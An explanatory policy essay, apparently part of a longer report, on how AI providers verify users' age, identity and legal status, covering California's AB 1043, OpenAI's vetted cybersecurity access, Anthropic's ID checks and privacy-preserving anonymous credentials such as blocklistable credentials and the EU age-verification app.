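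Common Sense Media's week of testing may have been too short for a system that studies patterns over time, and its few test accounts can't establish an error rate. But OpenAI shouldn't need a pattern when a user says she is 13. That statement would be a good reason to ask her age, though not proof of it, since she could be writing a story or quoting her daughter. Asking would take less data than the system already uses.

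### Estimating age from a face

Software that estimates age from a selfie has improved, but it still can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs on large sets of photographs. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February 2026 that the most accurate program for South Asian women was off by 2.5 years on average.

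An average error of 2.5 years is large when the limit is 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.1 years, and the program will classify 37% of people who have just turned 17 as 18 or older.

A company can reduce these mistakes by setting a higher threshold, as shops do under Challenge 25, a policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID even though the legal age is 18. With a threshold of 25 and the same bell curve, only about 0.5% of those 17-year-olds would pass, but 94% of 20-year-olds would have to show a document. Most older adults would pass on facial estimation alone, so nearly all the document checks would fall on young adults.

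NIST measures the share of underage people a program mistakes for 25 or older. In 2024 the rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update. By May 2026 the best program had reached 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is still more than three times the rate in the bell-curve example, probably because real programs sometimes make much larger mistakes than a bell curve predicts.

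### California's age brackets

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also known as AB 1043, gives app developers an age signal that contains very little information. The state enacted it in October 2025 and amended it in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system provider, such as Apple or Google, must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. An app requests a signal when the user downloads and launches it, and receives one of four brackets:

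- under 13
- 13 to 15
- 16 or 17
- 18 or older

An age bracket reveals much less than a birth date. The last 80 years contain about 29,000 dates, so in a town of 100,000 people only three or four would share each birth date, while thousands would share each bracket.

The law does not require anyone to verify the age. A parent is supposed to enter it, but a teenager who sets up his own phone can claim to be 25. The signal therefore still relies on asking, though a parent can answer once for all apps. The law forbids companies from prompting users to change their answers.

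A developer must generally rely on the age bracket, but if it has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different, it must use that instead. If a phone reports that a user is an adult but she keeps telling ChatGPT that she is 13, OpenAI might have to treat her as 13. Homework questions at four in the afternoon probably wouldn't be enough. Developers face penalties of up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, although under GovBuddy's text, those who make a good faith effort aren't liable for a wrong signal. As with location data and sanctions, a company that analyzes more of what its users write may also have to act on more of it.

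The system has gaps. The signal describes the device's main user, so a child who borrows her father's laptop may look like an adult. Devices set up before 2027 may not send a signal until July of that year, and the law exempts distributors of open-source operating systems. An April draft would have made browsers pass the age bracket to certain websites, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. If OpenAI receives a signal through its app, it must apply what it learned to the same user's account on its website, but someone who uses ChatGPT only in a browser sends no signal.

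The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the removal of the browser rules but still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. EFF says the law makes companies block young people from lawful speech. The text tells developers to use the signal to comply with other laws and doesn't directly order them to block anything, but a developer worried about penalties may well restrict more than those laws require.

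### Vetted access to hacking models

For cybersecurity, OpenAI asks people to prove that they deserve more trust. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels. The program now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analyzing malware or fixing vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red adds specialized models and covers authorized break-in tests.

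Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a security key, a small device they use to sign in. OpenAI learns almost nothing about the owner from the key, but a stolen password is useless without it. The identity check shows who applied for access, and the key is good evidence that the same person is still using the account.

Organizations may have to describe their security expertise, the work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. An organization approved for Red needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity risk. It must also send requests to that model from approved IP addresses.

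Daybreak is off by default, and an approved organization's administrators turn it on for chosen employees or projects. OpenAI forbids customers from building it into products for outsiders. A bank with 50,000 employees could therefore give Daybreak Red to 20 security testers, and OpenAI would not need to vet the other 49,980, who could keep using the standard models.

The program also doesn't require vetting for people who never apply. Without vetting, OpenAI would often have to treat professional testers and criminal hackers the same way. Vetting lets it relax safeguards for a small group while keeping them strong for the general public. Anthropic similarly reserves its Mythos models for approved partners.

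OpenAI treats zero data retention (ZDR) as a separate arrangement from Daybreak approval. If a project with ZDR uses GPT-6 Cyber, the customer must also set up Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse in encrypted records. This is sensible because a review before access can't show what an employee will do six months later or whether someone has broken into the company's systems.

For biology, a provider would have to know more than a user's identity. The scientists behind the chikungunya grant application may all have had valid passports, but to vet them properly, Anthropic would also have needed to know their employer, their project and probably who was funding it.

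Vetting can also exclude honest people. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After finding a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed the affected Blue users' access, apologized, and invited them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A security researcher could lose her tools during an investigation through no fault of her own.

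### Anthropic's identity checks

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the identity checks the company introduced in spring 2026 may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. This description is too vague for a user who gets a request to tell whether Anthropic suspects her of something, wants to check her age, or is checking people more or less at random.

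To verify their identity with Anthropic, a user needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic refuses photocopies, which makes forgery harder, as well as student IDs, temporary paper IDs and mobile driver's licenses. Refusing mobile licenses is worse for privacy, because some digital IDs let people prove their age without showing the rest of the document.

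Anthropic also uses Persona. The images stay on Persona's systems, where Anthropic can open them when needed, for example to review an appeal. As the legal controller of the data, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its help page gives no number of days. OpenAI's seven-day limit for age checks is much clearer. OpenAI also lets people cover their Social Security or national ID number before they photograph the document, an easy way to collect less data.

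### Leaked documents and people who have none

In 2025, a data breach exposed images of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. A vendor had been using the images to review users' appeals of decisions about their age. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites the breach as an example of the security risks of age checks on individual sites.

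A specialized vendor may protect documents better than dozens of separate companies would, but it is also a more attractive target. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, Persona's customers include Roblox, Substack and Reddit, according to Biometric Update.

Quick deletion limits the damage. At a steady rate of checks,

documents held at one time = documents checked per day × days kept

If a provider checked 100 million users evenly over a year and deleted each document after seven days, a thief who broke in would find about 1.9 million documents. If it kept every document, the thief would find up to 100 million. If it checked only one user in a thousand, with the same seven-day deletion, the thief would find about 1,900.

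Document checks also exclude people who have no accepted document or only an expired one. An adult in this position might still be able to leave ChatGPT's teen mode by taking a selfie, depending on the country. If Anthropic requires an ID to use a feature, someone without one has fewer options, although she can contact the company for help.

### When is it enough to check only some users?

A provider can check everyone, or wait for a trigger, such as a sign that a banned user has returned. The better choice depends on how many of the people it is looking for set off the trigger. Let T be the number of targets, r the share of them who set it off, and c the share whom a document check recognizes. Checking everyone then catches this many more targets than checking only on a trigger:

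(1 − r) × c × T

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom are banned people using new accounts. Using signals such as a reused payment card or device, it flags 8,000 of the banned people and 92,000 innocent ones. A document check recognizes 90% of the banned people who take it. The provider would catch 7,200 banned people by checking only the flagged users, and 9,000 by checking all 100 million.

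Checking everyone would catch another 1,800 returning users, but it would require collecting documents from another 99.9 million people, or 55,500 for each additional person caught. If 1% of users have no accepted document, it would also shut out a million people, compared with about a thousand under the triggered check. The triggered check is clearly better here unless each returning user is extremely dangerous.

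Someone who wants to misuse a powerful hacking model may give no warning signs until he gets access, so a provider should check everyone who asks for that model, not only those who have behaved suspiciously. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, and the burden is acceptable because relatively few people apply.

A trigger based on suspicion is harder on innocent users, because a classifier's mistake can mean that someone has to hand over a copy of her passport. The provider should first use evidence it already has, such as a payment record, and ask for a document only if that doesn't settle the question. It should also tell her why it is asking, unless the explanation would help abusers avoid detection.

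Triggered checks are of little use when a provider suddenly has to sort all its users. To verify 100 million people in one day, a vendor would have to process more than 1,100 every second, even if every user responded immediately. Checks already completed may not help either, because proof of age or of cybersecurity work would not have shown who was a foreign person under the June 2026 order.

In some emergencies, a provider could move everyone it hasn't verified to a safer version and restore full access as people prove their status. ChatGPT already does something similar for users whose age is uncertain. But the June order covered Fable 5 even with its safeguards, so Anthropic could offer unverified users only older models.

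## Can users prove one fact about themselves without revealing who they are?

A person can prove that she is over 18, or that she lives in France, without revealing her name, birth date or anything else that identifies her. She does this with an anonymous credential, a signed digital statement stored on her phone. Cryptographers worked out how to build these credentials decades ago, and seven EU countries are now piloting an age-check app based on the idea. An AI provider could use them to restrict people by age or legal status while holding almost no data about them. But a provider can't ban someone it can't recognize, so credentials for AI services also need a mechanism for banning anonymous users.

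### How an anonymous credential works

1. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks the person's identity document once.
2. The issuer signs a set of facts about her, called attributes, and sends the signed credential to her phone. The set might contain her birth date, her country of residence and a secret number that never leaves the phone.
3. When a service asks whether she is over 18, her phone produces a proof that an approved issuer signed a credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago.
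4. The service checks the proof using the issuer's public key. It learns that the answer is yes and nothing else about her.

The service doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't find out where she used the credential.

Showing the signed credential itself would let companies link her visits, because every digital signature is a unique string of data. If she showed the same one to a chatbot and a dating site, the two companies could compare records and see that they had the same visitor. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

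One of the simplest zero-knowledge proofs shows that a phone holds a secret number x. Everyone can see y = gˣ, where g is a fixed public number. The arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, which makes it easy to compute y from x but practically impossible to work backward. The phone picks a random number r and sends a = gʳ. The service replies with a random challenge c, and the phone answers with s = r + cx. The service then checks that

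gˢ = a × yᶜ

This holds because both sides equal g raised to the power r + cx. Someone who doesn't know x could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, and the service can't work out x from the answer because it doesn't know r. Proofs about ages and signatures are more complicated but follow the same principle.

### Why a provider can't ban someone it can't recognize

If each visit comes with a fresh proof, nobody can tell that two visits came from the same person, a property called unlinkability. Suppose 10,000 adults use a chatbot this way, without accounts, and one of them keeps asking for malware. The provider can refuse each request, but it can't ban her because it can't tell that the requests came from one person.

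A service that can't ban individual anonymous users may ban all of them. Websites have faced this problem for years with Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues explain in *Nymble* that website administrators can't block one abusive Tor user by IP address, so they block every known exit point, which shuts out well-behaved users too.

Cryptographers have developed several remedies, and each gives up a different amount of privacy.

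| Design | Can the provider ban someone? | Can it see a pattern over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinkable proof alone | No | No |
| One pseudonym per service | Yes | Yes, within that service |
| Blocklistable credential | Yes | In some versions, it can limit the number of flagged visits |
| Rate-limited tokens | Only by refusing to issue more | No, but it can cap each person's use |

### One pseudonym per service

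The most useful remedy for an AI provider is probably a code that the phone computes from its secret key and the service's name:

code = F(secret key, service name)

F is a function similar to a keyed hash. The phone also proves, in zero knowledge, that the secret key belongs to a validly signed credential, so the user can't invent a code. OpenAI would see the same code every time she came back, but Anthropic would see a different one, and the two companies couldn't tell that both codes belonged to one person.

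This code serves the same purpose as a hashed safety identifier, but the provider doesn't have to rely on an app company to create it, and nobody can identify the user by hashing a list of email addresses. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, a user can't get a new code by switching to a new email address. A provider that required the code at sign-up could recognize a banned user who returned, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

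The drawback is that the code links all of a person's conversations with one provider, and what she writes may identify her. The phone could limit this by including the month in the calculation, so that she gets a new code every month. The provider could then see a pattern that developed over two weeks in May but couldn't connect her May conversations to her June ones. Bans would also lapse at the end of the month, unless the provider combined the codes with a ban list.

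Lost phones are another difficulty. If the secret key is lost with the phone, the replacement credential produces new codes, so a banned user could return by falsely reporting her phone lost. The issuer could keep a copy of the key and restore it, but then the issuer could compute her code for every service she uses. Limiting the number of replacements is less intrusive, though it would let some banned people back in.

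*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) brought this kind of credential into AI policy. Its authors worried that AI would let one person pose convincingly as thousands, so they proposed a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a separate pseudonym at each service. The 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, and included Alan Rozenshtein, who later analyzed the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

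A personhood credential makes accounts scarce, though it doesn't show whether the holder is dangerous. That scarcity would still have helped against the companies that copied Claude. If each account had required a different person's credential, Alibaba would have needed to find thousands more people willing to lend theirs to replace its thousands of banned accounts.

World, the best-known system of this type, predates the proposal. Co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, it launched publicly in 2023 and scans people's irises to give each person a single credential. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there. The European Union has since focused on proving age, which is much easier than proving that someone is a unique human.

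### Proving that you are not on a ban list

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007), in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, showed how a service can ban someone without being able to recognize her. Each visit leaves behind a ticket, which is a pair of numbers b and t. The phone uses a new b every time and computes t = bˣ from its secret number x. If the service later decides that a visit was abusive, it adds that visit's ticket to its ban list. Every visitor's phone must then prove that it did not produce any ticket on the list:

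tᵢ ≠ bᵢˣ for every ticket i

A small example uses only the remainders after division by 23. Alice's secret number is 6. On her first visit b is 2, and 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so her ticket is (2, 18). On her second visit b is 3 and the ticket is (3, 16). Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long, so the service can't tell that two such tickets came from one phone. If the service bans the ticket (2, 18), Alice's phone can't prove that it didn't produce that ticket, and the service learns only that somebody on its list tried to return. Bob's secret number is 4, and 2⁴ leaves 16 instead of 18, so he gets in.

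Earlier systems either relied on a third party that could unmask anyone or automatically exposed people who broke a rule that software can check, such as the rule against spending the same digital coin twice. Neither suits AI misuse very well. Deciding whether a question about a virus is dangerous often takes a human reviewer. The scheme from Tsang and colleagues allows time for this, because the service can decide long after the visitor has disconnected. The credential removes the need for identity data, but the provider still needs an abuse monitoring log that keeps each conversation with its ticket for a while so the reviewer can read it.

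In the early schemes, the server's work grows in proportion to the length of the ban list. If checking each entry took a millisecond, a list of 1,000 bans would add one second to every visit, and a list of a million would add almost 17 minutes. Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) designed *SNARKBlock* so that the server's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Going from 1,000 bans to a million then roughly doubles the part of the work that depends on the list.

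Lifting a ban is harder in this design. According to *ShadowBlock* (2025), removing a single entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all the remaining users to generate new proofs, which gives a provider less incentive to restore a wrongly banned student. *ShadowBlock* proposes an alternative for lists that change often. AI providers would need something like it, because their classifiers make mistakes and OpenAI already can't unblock a safety identifier.

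A ban list can also exclude only people who have been flagged for misuse a chosen number of times, as in *BLAC*, a later version of Tsang, Au and colleagues' scheme. A provider could list the ticket of every flagged visit and ask each visitor to prove that, for example, fewer than 20 of the tickets are theirs. This works much like counting flags per account, but without accounts. It would not have exposed the Chinese espionage group that split its attacks into harmless-looking tasks, because the provider could not have read those tasks together.

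Providers could also share their lists of banned users. Someone OpenAI banned for trying to build a weapon would then fail Anthropic's check too, without either company learning who she was. Mistaken bans would also spread to other providers, so companies should share only bans that a human has reviewed.

### Tokens that limit how much one person can do

Privacy Pass, a protocol published in 2018 and standardized in 2024, gives people anonymous tokens that each work once. The issuer signs each token without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper that copies the signature onto the slip inside. When someone later uses a token, the service can verify the signature but can't tell which signing request the token came from.

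If an issuer gives each verified person 100 tokens a day, nobody can make more than 100 requests a day without using someone else's tokens. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic named in February 2026 generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 100 requests a day for 30 days, they would have needed the tokens of about 5,300 real people, and recruiting real people is much harder than creating fake accounts. But the limit would also block many programmers, who send more than 100 requests on a busy day, and it would not stop someone who needs only one good answer about a pathogen.

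A provider can also use tokens to exclude people. Tsang and colleagues describe an older scheme in which the service gives the user a new token at the end of each session and can block her by withholding it. The drawback is that the service has to judge her while she is still connected. An automatic classifier can do that, but a reviewer who reads the conversation later can't.

Apple already attaches a single-use token to each AI request sent to its Private Cloud Compute. The token shows that the request is authorized without tying it to a particular user. OpenAI and Anthropic still send people to Persona to check their age or identity.

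### The EU's age app and digital wallet

The European Commission presented its free, open-source age verification app in April 2026. According to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026), a user first proves her age to an issuer that her country has approved, which could be a bank or a post office. According to the Commission's *Threat Model*, she can do this with her national electronic ID, or by scanning the chip in her passport and letting software compare her face with the passport photo. The issuer then sends her phone a batch of about 30 signed statements that she is over 18. They last for up to three months, after which she has to prove her age again.

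If the phone supports zero-knowledge proofs, the app presents one. On other phones, the app sends one of the signed statements and then deletes it, so no two services see the same one. A service that receives a signed statement can see which issuer signed it, which usually reveals the user's country.

A chatbot should ask for the proof once and record "over 18" on the user's account. If it asked at every login, someone who logs in daily on an older phone would use up her batch of proofs in a month. The account would still link her visits, so the proof would not make her anonymous. But the provider would never hold her passport or birth date, so a thief couldn't steal them from it.

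The European Commission's age verification app has become more private since the spring, at least in its specification. In April, the zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but not on iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the specification only recommended these proofs. The Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made them mandatory in August, with the single-use statements as a fallback.

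EFF reported that the zero-knowledge features worked only in a closed demonstration version, not in the software available to the public, and that a researcher had used a browser extension to make the system accept the same over-18 token repeatedly. The design forbids such reuse, so the fault was in the software rather than the mathematics, but it could still let a child get past the check.

France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the app. In September, the Commission expected it to be available throughout the EU by the end of 2026. The broader EU Digital Identity Wallet, which will also hold driving licenses and education records, is behind schedule. Every member state was supposed to offer one by December 24, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely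 to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

In September, the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would extend age checks to AI services, with the wallets as the long-term method, according to Burt (2026) in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*. The act could take effect soon, but the member states and the European Parliament would have to approve it first.

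### Lending and selling credentials

A valid proof shows that somebody over 18 enrolled, but not that the same person is now typing. An adult can pass the check for a child sitting next to her, or use her own ID to enroll the child's phone. The European Commission also worries about "attestation as a service", in which adults take money to enroll other people's devices.

Its defenses mainly limit the scale of the problem. The app can check that the phone is near the computer where the user is browsing, which stops a teenager from having a stranger in another city scan the QR code. Issuers should limit how many batches one person can obtain, and the three-month expiry forces a seller to keep getting new ones. The Commission rejected a face scan at every use as too invasive. Most of the security experts in TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem* still thought the system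 might fail because people could bypass it so easily.

The Commission accepts the remaining risk partly because being over 18 is a low-stakes fact. Access to a powerful hacking model is worth far more than access to an adult website, so people would try harder to buy it. Unlinkability also protects the sellers, because one adult could pass the check for 100 strangers and the provider would see 100 apparently unrelated adults. If each person had a fixed pseudonym for each service, the provider would see the same pseudonym 100 times and could allow it only one account. A seller would then have to give up her own access, and she could lose it permanently if the buyer misbehaved.

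### Issuers and the people they leave out

EFF argues that an authoritarian government could pressure an issuer into taking away a person's access to online services. Better cryptography doesn't answer this serious objection, because somebody always has to decide who gets a credential. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi likewise warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that central authorities create new points of control. Several independent issuers would help, as long as services accept all of them.

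EFF's claim that issuers could track each use of a credential is less convincing. In the EU's design, the service checks the proof against a published list of issuers and never contacts the issuer. A dishonest issuer could secretly keep copies of the signed statements and match them with copies from a service, but only for phones that use the fallback instead of zero-knowledge proofs, which give the service nothing to match.

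Someone who stole an issuer's signing key could produce unlimited false proofs. The EU app doesn't require any way to revoke individual statements, so false ones could circulate for up to three months. The Commission advises anyone who uses the design for higher-stakes decisions to add revocation. A provider that relied on credentials to control access to dangerous models should certainly do so.

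People without a suitable phone or document can't use the app. The Commission decided to support older phones that protect secret keys less well, because it thought excluding their owners would be worse. This makes credentials easier to copy, so excluding those phones might be justified when the credential gives access to an AI model that can hack. For ordinary age checks, a provider should offer an alternative, such as a selfie estimate or a check in person.

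### What IP addresses give away

A proof can hide a person's name, but the provider still receives the IP address of the connection used to send it. If the provider logs that address along with the person's payment card and browser details, it may be able to link visits that the cryptography was supposed to keep separate. The Commission says services must not add trackers to age-check pages, but the cryptography does not prevent them from doing so.

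The user could send her requests through a relay that hides her IP address, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute. But US sanctions depend largely on where people are, and a provider that sees only the relay's IP address can't tell whether the user is in Canada or Iran. A credential showing that she lives in Canada wouldn't rule out that she is visiting Iran. It would be better for the relay to pass on the user's country and withhold her IP address, if the provider can trust the relay's operator.

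### A credential that shows only US-person status

An order like the one of June 2026 would be a much harder test of such proofs than an age limit. A credential could show only whether its holder is a US person, which here means anyone who is not a foreign person under the export rules. If most eligible users had had one on June 12, Anthropic could have asked for the proof at login and kept serving those in the United States who passed.

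Anthropic would not have needed to collect anyone's status in advance, which is the main advantage over a database of nationalities. The information would have stayed on people's phones until an order made it relevant.

No American institution is the obvious one to issue these credentials. The State Department could issue them to passport holders, but only about half of Americans have a passport. The immigration service could cover permanent residents and refugees. State motor vehicle offices reach more people, though most of their licenses don't show citizenship. A private company could check passports and green cards and sign the results, but the government would probably trust it less than its own agencies.

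Users would also need to have the credentials before the order. In the earlier example, checking the documents of all 27 million eligible users between the order and that night's shutdown would have required about 1,600 checks per second. Spreading the checks over the 18 days that the order lasted would have required about 17 per second, which a large verification company might manage. A user who already had the credential could have shown it in seconds. Few people would get one just in case the government restricted a chatbot, so it would have to be useful for something else, such as opening a bank account.

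It is doubtful that the Commerce Department would accept such a proof. Liability is generally strict, so the government could penalize a company for serving a foreign person who had borrowed a valid credential. If one in a thousand of the 27 million lent theirs to a foreign person, 27,000 foreign persons would get access without a license. That is a tenth of the number in the example where one in a hundred people lied about their status, but officials who feared foreign military intelligence might still find it far too many.

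Officials might also want to know whom Anthropic had served. Anthropic could keep the proofs to show that it had checked everyone, but it couldn't produce a list of names. Giving each user a separate pseudonym for each service would be a reasonable compromise, because investigators could ask Anthropic to close a suspicious account and examine its activity without identifying every other user. The credential should be tied to the phone's secure hardware, and the issuer should be able to revoke it if the holder loses permanent residency.

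The credential wouldn't cover everything in the June order, which also depended on where users were and where business customers were incorporated. An automated agent has no nationality to prove, so the company that operates it would have to take responsibility for the people who use its output.

Commerce could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in advance which issuers it trusts and promising not to penalize a provider that properly checks their credentials if someone uses a borrowed one. The Treasury already accepts an imperfect check under its Cuba sanctions, which let companies reasonably rely on what customers tell them about themselves. Without a similar promise from Commerce, a provider's lawyers would probably give the same advice as in June, however good the cryptography was.
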